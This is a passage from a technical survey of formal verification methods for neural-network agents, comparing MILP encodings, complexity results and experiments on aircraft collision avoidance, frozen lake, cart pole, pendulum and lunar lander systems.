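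Solving time depends more on the number of undecided units than on the size of the network. In one comparison of digit classifiers, the largest had 48,064 units, but only about 312 were undecided for an average image. Two smaller classifiers shared a design with 4,804 units but were trained differently to resist small alterations. One had about 121 undecided units and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had about 546 and took 136 seconds. These figures are for very small input regions, in which each pixel changes by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and larger regions leave more units undecided.

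Akintunde and colleagues use linear bound propagation inside their agents' networks and interval arithmetic for the rest of the transition. The bounds on each state are computed from the bounds on the previous one, so looseness accumulates over several steps. The rule for "there is an action" can make this worse because it uses one set of variables for the chosen successor, and the bounds on those variables must cover every successor the solver might choose.

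In the frozen lake example, Akintunde and colleagues represent the agent's position by nine numbers, one for each tile, with 1 for the agent's tile and 0 for the others. An agent that tries to move down from the middle tile may arrive on any of three tiles. The bounds for the next state therefore allow each of these three numbers to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as if the agent could be on all three tiles at once. The single program took 9.5 seconds to prove that the agent avoids the holes for five steps and 3,476 seconds for eight. For nine steps, it did not finish within an hour.

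The aircraft's possible next states are much closer together, because the pilot's accelerations differ only slightly, and the bounds remained tight even after ten steps. In Akintunde and colleagues' first paper on one equipped aircraft, with an initial descent rate of 19.5 ft/s, checking a four-step property with the single program did not finish within two hours. In the journal version, it took 0.14 seconds. They had tightened the bounds on advisories and accelerations and left out networks that the bounds excluded, but they had also switched to a newer version of the solver and a faster computer, so the improvement is not due to the bounds alone. Tight bounds were not available for every encounter. With initial descent rates between 39 and 40.5 ft/s, close to the boundary between safe and unsafe starting positions, ten-step checks took between one minute and half an hour.

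## One program or many: computational cost and the two-aircraft experiment

The encoding described so far produces one program and leaves every choice to the solver: which action the group takes, how the others reply, and which half of an "or" holds. Akintunde and colleagues also define a compositional encoding, which produces a separate program for each combination of these choices before the solver starts. A formula fails in some initial state if and only if at least one of the programs for its negation is feasible.

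### The compositional encoding

Each formula now yields a set of programs:

- **Basic fact.** The set contains one program with the constraints for that fact.
- **φ or ψ.** The set contains all the programs for φ and all the programs for ψ.
- **φ and ψ.** The encoding merges every program for φ with every program for ψ, so three programs and four programs make twelve.
- **⟪Γ⟫X φ.** Each joint action of Γ gets its own programs. Each of these contains one successor state for every joint action of the other agents, and φ must hold in all of them.
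- **⟦Γ⟧X φ.** Every program contains one successor state for each joint action of Γ. The programs differ in how the other agents reply to each of these actions.

The binary variables for ReLU units and highest scores remain, so each program is still a MILP.

In the number line example, each of the four final positions can be far on the left or far on the right. The compositional encoding therefore gives 2^4 = 16 programs per starting point, each with seven binary variables instead of eleven. Splitting on such small details gains little, so in practice Akintunde and colleagues leave an "or" between basic facts to the solver.

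The number of programs grows much faster when agents have choices at every step. In a counterexample to ⟪own⟫X safe in VCAS[2], the intruder has two replies to each of the ownship's two accelerations, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 programs. For ⟦int⟧X safe, the intruder picks a single acceleration that must work against both of the ownship's, so there are only two programs.

With more steps, both successor states need their own set of programs for the remaining steps, and the encoding merges the two sets in every possible way. If N programs cover the remaining steps, adding a step gives (2N)² programs for ⟪own⟫ and 2N² for ⟦int⟧. By these rules, the totals are:

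| Steps k | Successor states in each program | Programs for ⟪own⟫X^k safe | Programs for ⟦int⟧X^k safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 14 | 16,384 | 128 |
| 4 | 30 | about 1.1 billion | 32,768 |
| 5 | 62 | about 4.6 × 10^18 | about 2.1 billion |

### Running the programs in parallel

The programs are independent, so several processors can solve them in parallel. Once one program is found feasible, the property has failed and the remaining programs need not be solved. Proving that a property holds takes longer, because every program must be shown to be infeasible.

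Building all the programs first would use a lot of memory and leave the processors idle in the meantime. For their later experiments on single neural agents, Akintunde and colleagues therefore generate programs one at a time and add them to a queue, which eight worker processes draw from by default. This version accepts only formulas about *some* successor, which is enough to search for a run that violates a safety property.

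It also discards some programs without solving them. For example, if the bounds on an altitude are −116 and −112 feet and the formula requires at least −100, the program cannot have a solution.

### The size of the single program

Suppose there are K agents and an environment, each with at most b permitted actions, and the formula covers d steps. There are then at most b^(K+1) joint actions. If the members of Γ have g joint actions, and the other agents and the environment together have r, one step of ⟪Γ⟫X or ⟦Γ⟧X needs g·r sets of transition constraints. Under the rules for formulas, the first operator has r successor states and the second has g, each with its own copy of the remaining constraints.

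Akintunde and colleagues give the two extremes, where Γ contains all the agents and the environment. Here |S| is the length of the system's description and |V| is the length of the constraints for the basic fact at the end.

- **⟪all⟫X^d** has one successor state per step. The program's size is of the order of b^(K+1) · (d·|S| + |V|), so it grows in proportion to d.
- **⟦all⟧X^d** has up to b^(K+1) successor states for every state of the previous step. The size is of the order of b^((K+1)·d) · (|S| + |V|), so it grows exponentially with d.

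The solver receives the negated formula, so "every run is safe at step d" leads to the smaller program and "some run is safe at step d" to the larger one.

In both cases, growth is exponential in the number of agents unless only one agent ever has a choice. With that restriction, the factor b^(K+1) shrinks to b.

VCAS[2] has four joint actions, so a program covering every run of five steps would contain 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 successor states. The two strategic formulas need only two successors per state, for a total of 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62.

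"Safe" depends only on altitude, so the last 32 of these need no new advisories. Each of the other 30 needs at least one network evaluation per aircraft, for a total of at least 60 evaluations and 18,900 ReLU units.

### How hard the problem is in general

Akintunde and colleagues place the problem between the complexity classes PSPACE and coNEXPTIME. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. coNEXPTIME contains the problems for which every "no" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

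#### The lower bound

Verifying a NIS against bATL* is PSPACE-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. The proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, such as

∀x₁ ∃x₂ ((x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)).

This one is true, because x₂ can always take the opposite value to x₁. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Akintunde and colleagues turn any formula of this kind into a system with one neural agent:

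1. The state lists the variables, each with the value −1 for "not set yet", and has one more place for the number of satisfied clauses. The example has two clauses.
2. The network finds the first variable that is not set and outputs its position.
3. The environment sets this variable to 0 or 1. Both can happen, so the run branches.
4. When all variables have values, the network counts the satisfied clauses, and one more step writes the count into the state.

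The property has one temporal operator per variable: "for all successors" for ∀ and "for some successor" for ∃. At the end, all the clauses must be satisfied. The system has this property exactly when the original formula is true. (The published property lacks an operator for the step that writes the count, but adding one repairs the proof.)

The system has a single initial state, so the difficulty comes from alternating between the quantifiers "all" and "some", not from infinitely many initial states. The result also holds for a NIS because a NIS with one agent can represent the same system.

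#### The upper bound

The upper bound follows from the size of the single program, which is at most exponential. To show that a property fails, a nondeterministic algorithm can guess the values of the binary variables and then solve the remaining linear program in time polynomial in its size. The whole check takes exponential time, so the problem is in coNEXPTIME.

#### Bounded safety with one neural agent

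Verifying that every run of a single neural agent stays safe for k steps is coNP-complete. A counterexample is an initial state and one run of k steps, and the program that describes them has polynomial size. If the program is feasible, it has a solution with polynomially many digits, so an algorithm can check the counterexample in polynomial time. The lower bound comes from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some input gives a network a certain output, and it already applies when k = 1.

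#### The gap

Akintunde and colleagues leave open whether a property that fails for a NIS always fails in some initial state that takes only polynomially many digits to write down. If it does, the general problem is PSPACE-complete, and checking bounded safety is coNP-complete for any number of agents. Their proof does not settle this because the single program and its solutions can both be exponentially large.

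No later publication appears to have settled the question, but there is reason to expect that the answer is yes. For bounded safety, one can first guess the joint action at every step. The program for a fixed sequence of joint actions contains only d transitions, even with many agents, so the argument for a single neural agent seems to apply here too.

For other formulas, we can use the standard fact that if a list of linear inequalities has a solution, it has one whose length depends on the number of unknowns and the length of each inequality, but not on the number of inequalities. Once all binary variables in the single program are fixed, every later state is a linear function of the initial state. The exponentially many constraints then involve only the few numbers in the initial state, and each constraint is short, so a short initial state should be enough. This is only a sketch of a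 proof. A positive answer would not make the solver faster, since PSPACE-complete problems can still take exponential time.

### The two-aircraft experiment

Akintunde and colleagues implemented both encodings in VENMAS, a Python tool that uses the commercial solver Gurobi 9.0. The user supplies a NIS, a formula and a box of initial states, and chooses whether to solve the single program, the compositional encoding's programs in parallel, or those same programs one after another.

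They tested VENMAS on VCAS[2] on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-7700K and 16 GB of memory, limiting each check to one hour. Both aircraft start with the advisory "clear of conflict", with the ownship descending and the intruder climbing, each at 5 ft/s. The four sets of initial states described earlier all lie inside the unsafe band, so each check tests whether the aircraft can be outside it at step k.

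Each cell below gives the time in seconds for the single program, the parallel mode and the sequential mode, in that order. A dash means the mode did not finish within an hour.

| Formula | −30 ft | 10 ft | 50 ft | 90 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟪own⟫X safe | 0.04 / 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.08 / 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.05 / 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.04 / 0.48 / 0.97 |
| ⟪own⟫X^2 safe | 0.53 / 1.67 / 1.29 | 4.17 / 4.07 / 3.16 | 0.16 / 13.63 / 41.82 | 0.16 / 13.88 / 42.64 |
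| ⟪own⟫X^3 safe | 303 / 104 / 59 | 994 / – / – | 0.67 / – / – | 0.85 / – / – |
| ⟪own⟫X^4 safe | – / – / – | – / – / – | 3.20 / – / – | 3.40 / – / – |
| ⟪own⟫X^5 safe | – / – / – | – / – / – | 9.63 / – / – | 9.22 / – / – |
| ⟦int⟧X safe | 0.04 / 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.08 / 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.05 / 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.04 / 0.37 / 0.57 |
| ⟦int⟧X^2 safe | 0.52 / 1.23 / 1.17 | 4.25 / 3.07 / 2.99 | 0.16 / 2.21 / 5.66 | 0.16 / 2.47 / 5.76 |
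| ⟦int⟧X^3 safe | 907 / 55 / 22 | 934 / 565 / 1,824 | 0.66 / 69 / 214 | 0.84 / 101 / 310 |
| ⟦int⟧X^4 safe | – / – / – | – / – / – | 3.21 / – / – | 3.38 / – / – |
| ⟦int⟧X^5 safe | – / – / – | – / – / – | 9.51 / – / – | 9.23 / – / – |

At 50 and 90 feet, the single program settled both formulas for all five steps in under ten seconds each. At −30 and 10 feet, no mode completed more than three steps. The compositional encoding did not complete more than three steps at any altitude, which is unsurprising given the number of programs it needs for four.

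#### Why the altitudes differ

Akintunde and colleagues believe that the single program does better at 50 and 90 feet because a solver takes less time to show that one program with tight bounds is infeasible than to work through many programs. They think the compositional encoding benefits at −30 and 10 feet from stopping at the first feasible program.

The equations of motion partly support this. No acceleration exceeds 11.7 ft/s² in either direction. From a start near −30 feet, the relative altitude after two seconds is between −58.8 and 38.8 feet, and from a start near 10 feet it is between −18.8 and 78.8. Both formulas are therefore false for one and two steps, whatever advisories the networks output, and a feasible program exists. But the formulas are also false at 50 feet for k = 1, because the aircraft are then between 46.3 and 73.7 feet apart, so the explanation for 50 feet can apply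 only from the second step.

The sequential times at 50 feet suggest that it does apply there. For k = 2, checking ⟪own⟫ took 41.82 seconds and checking ⟦int⟧ took 5.66 seconds, a ratio of 7.4. The numbers of programs, 64 and 8, have a ratio of 8, so the times are close to what one would expect if the solver had to go through every program, as it must when a property is true.

The explanation for −30 and 10 feet fits the results less well. At 10 feet, only the single program decided ⟪own⟫X^3 safe, after 994 seconds, while both compositional modes timed out. For k = 1, the single program was fastest at every altitude.

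Solving programs in parallel did not always help either. At −30 feet, the sequential mode took 59 seconds for ⟪own⟫X^3 safe, and the parallel mode took 104. If one of the first programs is feasible, solving the others is unnecessary, and in parallel mode eight solvers share one processor. At 10 feet, however, ⟦int⟧X^3 safe took 1,824 seconds sequentially and 565 in parallel.

Akintunde and colleagues conclude that the method can verify small systems but is difficult to scale up. The number of ReLU units and other non-linear parts grows rapidly with the number of steps, and the heavy branching in strategic formulas makes this worse. Akintunde and colleagues could not predict which encoding would be faster for a given problem.

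### Experiments with a single neural agent

Checking a safety property of a single agent avoids this branching problem, because one run is enough to refute the property. Akintunde and colleagues tested both encodings on the model with one equipped aircraft, in which the pilot has three possible accelerations at each step. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it. The property requires the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically after k steps on every run. The compositional encoding produces 3^k programs, one for each sequence of accelerations.

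#### The first results

In the first version of the experiment, Akintunde and colleagues checked up to six steps with a two-hour limit. The compositional encoding was much faster than the single program. With an initial descent rate of 19.5 ft/s, where the property holds at every step, the compositional encoding took 797 seconds in parallel and 2,174 seconds sequentially to check six steps, while the single program timed out from four steps onwards. With a descent rate of 28.5 ft/s, the single program took 751 seconds to find a violation at step five, while the compositional modes took 2.2 and 3.8 seconds.

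The separate programs were hardly smaller than the single one. For six steps, the largest separate program had 21,198 constraints and 17,933 variables, while the single program had 22,116 and 17,951. The single program needs only one successor state per step for this property, so it contains nearly the same networks as a separate program. The compositional encoding's advantage came from fixing the accelerations in advance, which also allows tighter bounds.

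In one counterexample, the aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 ft/s, and the network advises the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more at each of the first three steps. The pilot accelerates upwards at g/4, and after three seconds the aircraft is climbing at 1.65 ft/s but is only 97.7 feet above the intruder. In another, the aircraft is initially descending at 28.5 ft/s and spends four steps in the unsafe band before it recovers.

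#### The ranking reverses

In the journal version, Akintunde and colleagues extended the experiment to twelve descent rates and ten steps, with a one-hour time limit. With the improved bounds and the newer solver described earlier, the single program was now usually the fastest. For ten steps at 19.5 ft/s, it took 0.48 seconds, while both compositional modes took about 170 seconds. The compositional encoding had to generate 3^10 = 59,049 sequences of accelerations. Parallel solving did not help because the bounds alone ruled out every sequence.

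The results were mixed for faster descents:

| Descent rate (ft/s) | Steps | Single program (s) | Parallel (s) | Sequential (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.0 | 9 | 228 | 98 | 170 |
| 39.0 | 10 | 68 | 563 | 987 |
| 39.5 | 10 | 1,302 | 1,109 | 1,855 |
| 40.5 | 9 | 59 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 40.5 | 10 | 1,552 | 3,435 | – |
| 43.5 | 10 | – | – | – |

At 40.5 ft/s and nine steps, the compositional encoding finished in half a second because one of its first programs was feasible. At ten steps, it was slower than the single program, and the sequential mode timed out.

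#### The frozen lake

The compositional encoding was clearly better on the frozen lake. The agent starts in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid, the goal is in the opposite corner, and the other two corners are holes. Its network has two hidden layers of 32 units. Akintunde and colleagues trained it with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

The compositional encoding took 10 seconds to prove that the agent always avoids the holes over eight steps and 111 seconds over ten, whereas the single program did not get past eight steps. There is only one initial state, so fixing the direction of every slip also fixes the agent's position at each step. The bounds are then enough to decide every program without the solver.

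The agent cannot guarantee being at the goal after k steps. All three modes found counterexamples for every k up to ten, taking under half a second with the compositional encoding and at most 31 seconds with the single program.

In the starting corner, every direction the agent can choose has at least one outcome that pushes it against the edge of the grid. If the agent then stays on its tile, as in the usual version of the game, there is always a run on which it never leaves the corner. No network could then satisfy this property for any k, so the failure is not evidence of poor training. The property requires success on every run, however unlucky, and does not measure how likely the agent is to reach the goal.

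## Agents with memory and properties without a time limit

So far every property has covered a fixed number of steps. Engineers usually want properties without a time limit, for example that two aircraft never come too close or that a lander eventually reaches the ground. As mentioned earlier, checking such properties is undecidable in general. The proof shows where the difficulty comes from, and it does not rule out methods that work on some systems.

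### Why reachability without a time limit is undecidable

Akintunde and colleagues prove the result in the journal version of their work on single neural agents by building a system that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has finitely many internal states, a tape of cells that each hold a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, the machine follows a fixed table to write a symbol, move the head one cell left or right, and change its state. No algorithm can decide, for every machine and every input, whether the machine halts.

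Four numbers hold the machine's entire situation:

- the number of its internal state;
- the symbol under the head, which is 0, 1 or 2, with 0 for an empty cell;
- a decimal l whose digits are the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first;
- a decimal r that does the same for the right.

Suppose the tape contains 2 1 0 2 1 and the head is on the 0. Then l = 0.12 and r = 0.21. If the machine writes a 1 and moves right, the new l is (1 + 0.12)/10 = 0.112. Multiplying r by 10 gives 2.1. The whole part, 2, is the symbol now under the head, and the remainder, 0.1, is the new r.

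One step of the machine therefore requires multiplying by a few constants, looking up a table entry and taking the whole part of a number. In the construction, the environment's transition function does all of this, while the agent's network always outputs the same constant. Alternatively, the network can compute the step and the environment can copy its output. Either way, the system reaches the halting state if and only if the machine halts.

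The difficulty comes from real numbers, because a single real-valued variable can store a tape of any length. It arises even without infinitely many starting points or branching, since the system has one initial state and each state has one successor.

In a footnote, *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* objects that the network for the whole part cannot exist, since the whole part jumps at 1 and 2 and a ReLU network is continuous. The objection is correct for the claim as Akintunde and colleagues state it, which covers every number from 0 up to 3, but the proof needs the right answer only for numbers that can occur. Since the digits are never above 2, 10l and 10r lie between 0 and 0.3, 1 and 1.3, or 2 and 2.3. To detect a 2, the network uses the unit ReLU(3x − 4), which outputs 0 for x up to 1.3 and at least 2 for x from 2 upwards. Its output between 1.3 and 2 doesn't matter, so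 the theorem stands. The 2025 paper also has its own proof, which uses an earlier result that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines.

If the number of steps is fixed at k, the question becomes decidable, because k copies of the transition fit into a finite mixed-integer program. Akintunde and colleagues therefore dropped the unbounded "eventually" and "until" from their logic and kept only operators with a step limit. They argue that many faults appear within a few steps of the start, so a bounded check is a good way to find them. Repeating the check with increasing k will find any violation that occurs in a finite run, but if there is none, the checks never end.

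Undecidability rules out one algorithm for all systems. A method that sometimes answers "unknown" can still prove unbounded properties of particular systems.

### Networks that remember

A feed-forward policy responds only to the current observation. If it observes only a pendulum's angle, it cannot tell which way the pendulum is swinging, whereas an agent that remembers the previous angle can. Recurrent neural networks provide such a memory. They carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next:

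h_t = ReLU(W_h · h_(t−1) + W_x · x_t + b)

Here x_t is the observation at step t, and the network computes its action from the hidden state h_t. The modeller of a NIS decides which earlier percepts an agent copies into its private state, whereas training determines what a recurrent network's hidden state records. The numbers in that hidden state usually have no obvious meaning.

#### Unrolling the network

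*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) turns the recurrent network into a feed-forward one. It stacks n copies of the recurrent layer for a sequence of n observations, and each copy passes its hidden state to the next. The two networks give the same output on every sequence of that length, so the existing encoding for feed-forward networks applies. The paper's tool, RNSVerify, accepts two kinds of property: that a condition holds after k steps, and that one condition holds until another does, within k steps.

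Unrolling makes networks large. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) calculate that unrolling a network with n memory units for t steps adds (t − 1)·n units, and they consider the method feasible only for small networks and few steps. The network grows even faster in a closed loop because RNSVerify adds a separate unrolled network for each action. The first action needs one copy of the recurrent layer and the second needs two, so ten actions need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies, although the agent passes through only ten new hidden states.

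The unrolled network also has to carry each observation forward to the time step that uses it. RNSVerify offers two ways to do this. "Input on start" multiplies every observation by W_x in the first layer and carries the products forward. "Input on demand" carries the raw observations and multiplies each one when it is needed. In the experiment, the hidden state has 16 numbers and an observation has two, the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, so the first method carries 16 numbers per observation and the second carries two. For eight steps, the programs have 11,130 and 4,970 variables, respectively. The units that carry these values must be linear, since a ReLU would replace negative values with 0.

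The agent in the experiment pushes the pendulum with a force of −1 or 1. The pendulum starts upright or up to π/64 (about 3 degrees) to the right, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.3. The property requires that after n steps the pendulum leans no more than ε to the left. For eight steps, input on start took between 240 and 693 seconds depending on ε, while input on demand always took about 0.7 seconds. From the fourth step on, input on demand was faster in every test.

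For three steps and ε = π/70, RNSVerify found a violation. Starting upright and at rest, the agent keeps applying a force of −1 until the pendulum leans 0.046 radians to the left and is still moving left. The pendulum model is itself a ReLU network that approximates the true motion, so confirming the fault would require replaying the run on the real equations.

#### Encoding the hidden state directly

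*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) avoids the repeated copies of the recurrent layer by giving the hidden state at each step its own variables, which the constraints for the next step use. Ten actions then need ten copies instead of 55. The encoding is still exact and handles networks with several recurrent layers.

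Their three-page paper, which has no experiments, also contains a procedure for checking that a condition C always holds. The procedure computes a set that contains every action the network could choose while the environment satisfies C, whatever has happened before. It then checks whether these actions always keep C true. If they do, C always holds in a system that starts with C true.

The procedure is sound, but it fails on many true properties. Suppose C contains every state in which a cart is within one unit of the centre of its track. A cart at 0.99 that is moving outwards quickly will leave C whatever the agent does. The agent may never let the cart reach that state, but C contains it, so the check fails. The check also pairs every state in C with every action in the set, including actions that the network would choose only in other states.

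### Linear temporal logic for several agents

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti extended the method to several agents and a richer logic. A state of their system consists of the environment's state and every agent's hidden state. The networks determine the agents' actions, so branching can come only from the environment.

The environment may have infinitely many possible next states, as long as linear constraints describe them, so a modeller can include wind of any strength between two limits. Actions can also be real numbers, such as a torque. A NIS allows neither, because its strategic formulas, unlike formulas about all runs, require a copy of the successor state for each action.

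Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs, and a system satisfies a formula if all its runs do. Besides "at the next step", the logic has four temporal operators:

- **□φ**: φ always holds.
- **♦φ**: φ eventually holds.
- **ψ U φ** (until): φ holds at some step, and ψ holds at every step before it.
- **ψ R φ** (release): φ holds up to and including the first step at which ψ holds, or forever if ψ never does.

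They can nest. For instance, ♦□φ means that from some step onwards φ holds for good.

#### Three techniques for a fixed number of steps

The paper illustrates its techniques with a recurrent network that has two inputs, x_1 and x_2, both between 0 and 1 and free to change at every step. It computes

- y_1 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1),
- y_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2),
- z_t = ReLU(y_1 − y_2 + z_(t−1)), starting from z_0 = 0.

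The question is whether z can exceed 2 after three steps.

*Bound propagation through time* applies the interval or linear bounds described earlier to the hidden states as well as the environment, one step at a time. With intervals, y_1 lies between 0 and 1 and y_2 between 0 and 2, so y_1 − y_2 is at most 1 and the upper bound on z rises by 1 at each step. This proves z ≤ 2 after two steps, but after three steps the bound is 3 and the method returns "unknown".

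The bound is loose because it does not account for y_1 and y_2 depending on the same inputs. If x_2 ≥ x_1, then y_1 − y_2 = −2x_1, and otherwise it is −(x_1 + x_2). Neither is ever positive, so z stays at 0. Linear bounds capture part of this dependence. Relaxing the first unit gives y_1 ≤ (x_2 − x_1 + 1)/2, so y_1 − y_2 is at most 0.5. The bound on z then rises by only 0.5 per step, which is tight enough to verify the property for four steps but not for five.

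*Recursive MILP* is exact and extends the 2023 encoding to several agents and nested formulas. The number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps. For the example, the program contains nine ReLU units and the inputs of all three steps, and the solver finds that z_3 cannot exceed 2.

*Adaptive splitting* uses the ranges from bound propagation to find stable units, which need no binary variable. Here the second unit is stable, because x_1 + x_2 is never negative. Over three steps, this leaves six binary variables instead of nine.

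In the experiments, bound propagation runs first, and the MILP solver takes over only if the bounds are inconclusive.

#### What each method can settle without a time limit

Three methods apply these techniques to unbounded formulas. The table lists which answers each can give. All of them may also return "unknown".

| Method | □φ | ♦φ | ψ U φ | ψ R φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of up to k steps | refute | prove | prove or refute | prove or refute |
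| Lassos | – | refute | refute | refute |
| Invariants | prove | refute | refute | prove |

The first row uses only runs of limited length. If every run reaches φ within ten steps, then ♦φ is true. If some run violates φ at step ten, then □φ is false. Checking a finite number of steps cannot directly show that φ will always hold or never hold.

#### Lassos

A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state. If φ was false throughout, the environment can repeat the same choices and keep the run in the loop forever without reaching φ, which refutes ♦φ. For example, if the frozen lake agent from the earlier experiments can slip against the edge and stay in its starting corner, the loop has length one. For an agent with memory, the hidden state must also repeat, since otherwise the agent may act differently the second time round.

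Lassos require the exact encoding, because the ranges from bound propagation may contain states that no run reaches. They also cannot capture runs that avoid φ but never return exactly to an earlier state, such as those of a pendulum whose swings keep shrinking but never stop. Lassos add little for release formulas, since any violation of ψ R φ appears after finitely many steps.

The algorithm as printed can report a lasso that does not exist. For each number of steps, it collects the states that runs can reach without satisfying φ, and it reports a lasso when two of these sets overlap. But the overlap may come from two different runs. Suppose x starts between 0 and 1 and grows by 1 at each step, and φ is "x ≥ 5". After one step x lies between 1 and 2, so both sets contain 1, and the algorithm reports that φ may never hold, although every run reaches 5 within five steps. The paper's written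 definition of a lasso is correct, and a MILP can enforce it by requiring two states of the *same* run to be equal. The paper's reported refutations are reliable only if the implementation does this.

#### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains all the initial states and that no transition leaves. If every state in the set satisfies φ, then φ always holds. The 2023 procedure tests only whether C itself is an invariant, whereas the 2025 paper gives two ways to search for one.

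The minimal search starts from the initial states and adds the states the system can reach after one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. In the example network, z starts at 0 and is still 0 after one step, so the search ends there and proves that z ≤ 2 always holds. With interval bounds instead of exact sets, the computed range of z would grow forever and the search would never succeed.

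The maximal search starts from all conceivable states and applies the transition repeatedly. After t rounds, the remaining set contains every state the system can be in from step t onwards. If all of these states satisfy φ, and so do the states the system can reach before step t, then φ always holds. The method fails in the example because if z could start anywhere between 0 and 5, it could also stay where it is, so the set would never shrink.

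The maximal search works better when the system converges. Suppose x starts at 1 and halves at every step, and the property is |x| ≤ 1. The minimal search adds a new value in each round (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on) and never ends. The maximal search, starting from all values between −8 and 8, reaches the range from −1 to 1 after three rounds.

Comparing exact sets to see whether a step adds anything new requires checking whether some state is reachable in t steps but not by any shorter run. This condition has the form "some state such that all runs", which a single feasibility check cannot express. The same pattern makes it hard to prove that an agent can acquire knowledge. The paper does not explain how its exact version makes the comparison.

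### Experiments without a time limit

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti ran their tests on a 16-core workstation with a limit of 10,000 seconds per check. They replaced the trigonometric functions in the physics with piecewise-linear approximations.

In Cart Pole, a cart has to balance a pole by pushing left or right. The property requires that the cart always stays within one unit of the centre and that the pole's angle never exceeds ε. The angle bound limits the lean in one direction only. The three policies are networks with one layer of 16 units, one layer of 32, and two layers of 16.

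The smallest policy violated the property for all four values of ε, and the solver needed under three seconds each time. For the two-layer policy, the paper reports proofs for all four values in 5 to 12 seconds. For the 32-unit policy, the solver found a proof for the strictest value, π/40, in 41 seconds, but reached no verdict for π/30 or π/10.

These results are hard to reconcile with the algorithm. A proof for π/40 also covers every larger ε. The minimal invariant does not depend on ε, so a search that finds one at depth three for π/40 should also find one at that depth for the other values. For the two-layer policy, the paper reports that the maximal search produced three of the proofs after one round. That search starts from all states, including one where the cart is stationary near the end of the track, 4.8 units from the centre. One push could hardly bring this cart within one unit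 of the centre. Perhaps the implementation used a smaller state space or another variant of the algorithm. Until someone reproduces the figures, they are weak evidence that the search for invariants works on trained agents.

Even a correct invariant would apply to the approximated physics and might not hold for the real system. Over five steps, one can estimate how far the approximation drifts from the real system, but a property without a time limit has no final step up to which the drift can be estimated. A modeller could add an error range to every transition, which the framework allows because the environment may have infinitely many next states. An invariant for the system with these error ranges would also hold for the real one, provided that the ranges cover the true error.

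**Pendulum.** The agent has to swing a pendulum up. The property is that the pendulum's free end eventually reaches a height of at least 1 − ε, where 1 is upright. For a pendulum of length 1, ε = 0.15 allows a lean of about 32 degrees, and ε = 0.01 allows about 8 degrees. The search covered up to 20 steps.

The three policies are tiny networks by current standards, and bound propagation alone settled none of the twelve checks. The checks on the policy with 10 units, ranked worst of the three in the paper, finished fastest, and the one for ε = 0.01 took 183 seconds. Each check on the policy with 20 units took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds. For the policy with two layers of 10, one check finished in 8,626 seconds and the other three timed out.

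### Experiments with a fixed number of steps

**Lunar Lander.** This test compares the three generations of the method. The agent, which has two recurrent layers of 32 units, steers a landing craft in wind. The property is that the craft's tilt is below ε after t steps, for ε = π/30, π/20 and π/10. The table gives the range of times, in seconds, across the three values of ε.

| Steps t | RNSVerify | Recursive encoding of 2023 | Framework of 2025 |
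|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | timeout | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 8 | timeout | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Replacing the unrolled networks brought the largest gain, a factor of about 100 at five steps. The 2025 additions helped most at the start, where bound propagation settled every check for the first two steps without the solver. They made the method 1.3 to 1.8 times faster from step four to step eight, and 3.5 to 4 times faster at step ten. The paper describes the improvement at larger time steps as around an order of magnitude, but its own figures do not support this.

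**Simple Spread** is the only experiment with more than one agent. Two or four agents, each with two recurrent layers of 8 units, have to cover an equal number of landmarks while avoiding collisions. They start anywhere in a 2 × 2 square. Both properties concern only the first agent. One is that it reaches a landmark and stays there (♦□), and the other is that it keeps returning to one (□♦). Each operator has a limit of t steps, for t up to 9, so the formulas refer to positions up to 18 steps ahead. Verification time grew almost exponentially with t.

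The paper reports that the ♦□ formula is true and the □♦ formula false, which is impossible because the first implies the second. If the agent reaches a landmark within t steps and stays for t more, it is there at step t, and step t lies in every window covered by the □♦ formula. The two labels were most likely swapped, since the surrounding text describes the properties in the opposite order from the formulas. In that case the agent returns to a landmark within every window but does not stay.

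### Strategies, knowledge and memory

The two experiments without a time limit, Cart Pole and Pendulum, each involve a single agent, so nobody has yet demonstrated the unbounded methods on a team. The logic also has no operators for strategies or knowledge. The paper suggests alternating-time temporal logic as a future extension, but this would be useful only if the model's agents had a choice of actions.

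Knowledge would raise a different problem. An agent's local state would naturally include its hidden state, which consists of real numbers. One real number can record a history of any length, as in the encoding of the Turing machine's tape. If hidden states are indistinguishable only when exactly equal, a recurrent agent could therefore count as knowing everything it has ever observed, even if the record is in the twentieth decimal place and doesn't affect its actions. Treating hidden states within a small margin of each other as indistinguishable, as suggested earlier for real-valued percepts, would avoid this.

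## Systems with any number of agents

So far, every system has had a known number of agents. A robot swarm should work at any size, and its designers may not know how many robots will take part. Checking each size in turn would never end, and each check would soon take too long because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

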